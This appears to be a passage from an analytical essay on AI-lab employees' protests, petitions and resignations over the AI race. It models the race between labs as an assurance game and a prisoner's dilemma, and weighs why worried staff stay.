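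Google has since reversed much of what the protesters won. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its principles. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million. Staff did not resign in numbers that would have threatened the company. Some of the 2018 protesters had probably left by then, others may have changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine, and those who still objected had seen colleagues lose their jobs after the sit-ins.

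The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 prompted a new round of letters. Lee (2026) reported in Business Insider that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a petition against using their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The signatories were defending a competitor's position, whereas someone with a strong commercial motive would have been happy to see their own employer take a government customer from Anthropic.

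The title also suggests that the signatories saw a coordination problem. If one company refuses the Pentagon, another can take the contract, so refusing is more effective when staff at every company do it together. But the petition was also open to former employees, who risked much less by signing.

Six groups made similar demands in a statement published in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). They wanted Congress to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and to stop the government from buying personal data from brokers. The six include a union at Google's parent company and a union of video game workers. Because the signatories were organisations, the statement doesn't show how many AI researchers agreed.

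### Three resignations and a call for more

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years. He wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He thought the labs were stuck because even if one wanted to develop AGI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up. He gave this race pressure on companies as a reason for alarm, not as something that had made his own job impossible.

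Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry.

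In his thread on X, Coxon also tried to explain why his colleagues kept building something they thought might kill everyone. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He added that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but spoke more moderately to the press. This is one man's account of two workforces, and he had just rejected their reasoning, but few outsiders can compare the two companies.

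Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told the outlet that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares answers the suspicion that he issued his warning to raise their value. It doesn't rule out other motives, such as a wish for attention, since his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. However, there is no sign that he expected so many readers, and shares in a company about to go public are a lot to give up for publicity.

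David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". It also reported OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. A broken culture may result from a race, but it may also come from poor management or very fast growth. Unlike Adler and Coxon, Robinson did not clearly blame the race.

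On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urged safety-minded staff to do what these three had done. If many people followed this advice, it would change both the labs and the results of staff surveys. For example, if 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees were seriously worried and 100 of them left, the worried share would fall from 30% to 22%. The lab's staff would look calmer in the next survey even though nobody had changed their mind.

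### Departures and moves in numbers

Public exits are a tiny part of staff turnover. In May 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment profiles, reported that 80% of the Anthropic employees it followed were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If the departure rate was constant, about 11% of Anthropic's staff and 18% of OpenAI's left each year.

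At a company of 10,000 people, 18% is 1,800 departures a year. Even if the rate has halved since then, the few who resign with a public warning are well under 1% of those who leave. The rest may have left for more money, a start-up, a sick parent or the same reasons as Coxon. Until May 2024, when Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, so silence from people who left before then is not evidence that they were content.

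Journalists also report dramatic resignations and ignore ordinary hiring. Anthropic's staff grew by more than 4,300 between the end of 2024 and September 2026. This growth doesn't show that AI workers accept the race, because some recruits joined to work on safety. Nor do three resignations show that AI workers reject it, especially when thousands of people have joined.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one. Concern about safety could explain the flow, since Anthropic has long presented itself as the more careful company, but so could the prospect of shares in a smaller, faster-growing company. Either way, these engineers, like Coxon, were willing to work for the competitor they had recently been trying to beat, which counts against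 a strong commercial motive.

### A race between two labs

Most people who call the race dangerous have neither resigned nor asked their own employer to stop. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." One defence of those who stay is that they want all labs to slow down together and think slowing alone would be pointless or harmful.

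Two equally good labs, A and B, can each slow down or speed up. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100 points, unless a catastrophe destroys everything for both.

- If both go at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lab that speeds up alone has a 70% chance.
- The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 40% if only one speeds up, and 50% if both do.

A lab's expected score is 100 times its chance of winning times the chance that no catastrophe happens. If both labs slow down, each scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45.

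| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 45, B 45 | A 18, B 42 |
| **A speeds up** | A 42, B 18 | A 25, B 25 |

Both labs like it best when both slow down. A should do whatever it expects B to do, because matching B gives A 45 instead of 42 if B slows down, and 25 instead of 18 if B speeds up. Two labs that both want to go slowly can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it is at least 70% sure that B will.

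Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the players can solve it by learning that the others are willing to cooperate. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the United States, China and the labs can see that everyone else wants to slow down too. On this view, signing the statement can also change what rivals expect.

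The prisoner's dilemma, which Axios uses to describe the labs' position, is harder to escape. Suppose that a lab that speeds up alone has an 80% chance of winning instead of 70%. It would then score 48, and the lab that slowed down would score 12. Both labs would still rather both slow down, for 45 each, than both speed up, for 25 each, but each now does better by speeding up whatever the other does. Even a lab that is certain its rival will slow down has a reason to cheat, so trust is no longer enough and an agreement would need inspections and penalties to hold. With the other numbers unchanged, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a lone racer's chance of winning passes 75%.

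In the example, when both labs are racing and A slows down by itself, A's score falls from 25 to 18, but the chance of catastrophe also falls, from 50% to 40%. An employee who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would therefore want A to slow down. An employee who opposes slowing down alone must either care who wins or believe that it would do almost nothing for safety, perhaps because the other lab is more reckless. Hardly any of the public comments make clear which of these reasons applies.

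### Why worried people stay

Wanting a coordinated slowdown explains why an employee does not ask her own lab to stop. It explains less well why she stays there, since one engineer can leave without noticeably slowing the lab. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does", which is a reason for Anthropic not to slow down alone but does not by itself explain why he works there.

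Some staff may stay because they think their presence makes the outcome safer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's resignation by saying Coxon was right. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Huamani reported that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and they too had not resigned at the time.

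Hubinger's work is meant to reduce the danger he describes, so staying is consistent with what he says. His staying adds little if an equally careful person would take the job, but it may add a lot if the job would go to someone less worried or disappear.

It is harder for people who make models more capable to argue that their work itself is protective. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the kind of work that Coxon gave up. In his comment on the July statement, Joseph wrote that Claude had significantly sped up his team's progress and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous. Someone in his position can still argue that a careful company should be at the front, which Coxon says his own former colleagues believe. Many engineers trust their own employer more than the rest of the industry, so people at several competing labs may each believe this about their own lab.

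Pay and interesting work could also outweigh the worry. Stock-based pay at Anthropic rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. That averages about $360,000 each over six months, even if all of the roughly 5,300 people employed at the end of September already worked there. Individual amounts differ greatly, and the figure is an accounting cost rather than cash, but few people would give up that much without a strong reason.

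Asking people whether they are motivated by money reveals little. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if its stock went to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously on the workplace site Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that they thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Candidates who read that post will know what to say, so the question may help Anthropic hire people who care less about money, or it may only favor those who prepare better.

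AI graduates surveyed by CSET rated interesting work above salary, but it is harder to measure than pay. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. He apparently kept looking for them, perhaps because he enjoys the search, because OpenAI pays him well, or because he thinks someone less worried would find them instead.

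### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations can be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions about what she would do if her situation changed.

| Main reason for staying | All labs agree to a verified slowdown | Her lab overrules her on safety | She becomes free to sell her shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a slowdown, but only a coordinated one | Supports it, even if her shares lose value | No clear prediction | Little change |
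| Thinks her presence makes AI safer | Supports it if she thinks it reduces the danger | Leaves, or looks for a post with more influence | Little change |
| Pay | Opposes it if it would cut her pay | Stays | More likely to leave |
| Interesting work | Opposes it if it would make the work duller | Stays if the work is still interesting | Little change |

A verified slowdown would be the best test of staff's stated motives, but there hasn't been one yet. Share sales offer a more practical test. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026, and staff at newly listed companies can usually sell their shares after a waiting period of some months. If departures jump soon after that period ends, mostly among people with large holdings, money was keeping many of them there. The companies have the records to check this, but outsiders would have to rely on LinkedIn profiles.

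Even a clear jump in departures could have more than one explanation. A researcher who had stayed for her influence might also retire once she is rich, or use the money to start a safety organisation. The absence of a jump would be ambiguous too, since people who expect the share price to rise have a financial reason to stay.

Motives are hard to infer from choices alone, because a choice depends on at least what a person wants, what she believes, and what options she has. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic, signed the July statement, and thought that AI might kill everyone. Six weeks later Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Their choices are consistent with Hubinger caring less about the danger or more about his pay, but equally with him thinking that an alignment researcher can do more good inside the company than a pretraining researcher can.

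Staff can state their motives directly, but their statements may be unreliable. Hubinger could say why he stays, but he would be speaking as a senior employee of a company that was preparing to sell shares, and he may not know exactly how much the money matters to him. People who have left can speak more freely, though they also have their own decision to justify.

A study that combined what staff say with what they do would be more convincing than evidence of either alone. Researchers could ask several hundred lab employees, in confidence, why they stay and what would make them leave, and then follow the same people through a vesting date, a stock market listing and a dispute over safety. If an employee said she stayed for her influence, then lost it and resigned before her shares vested, that would be good evidence that she meant what she said.
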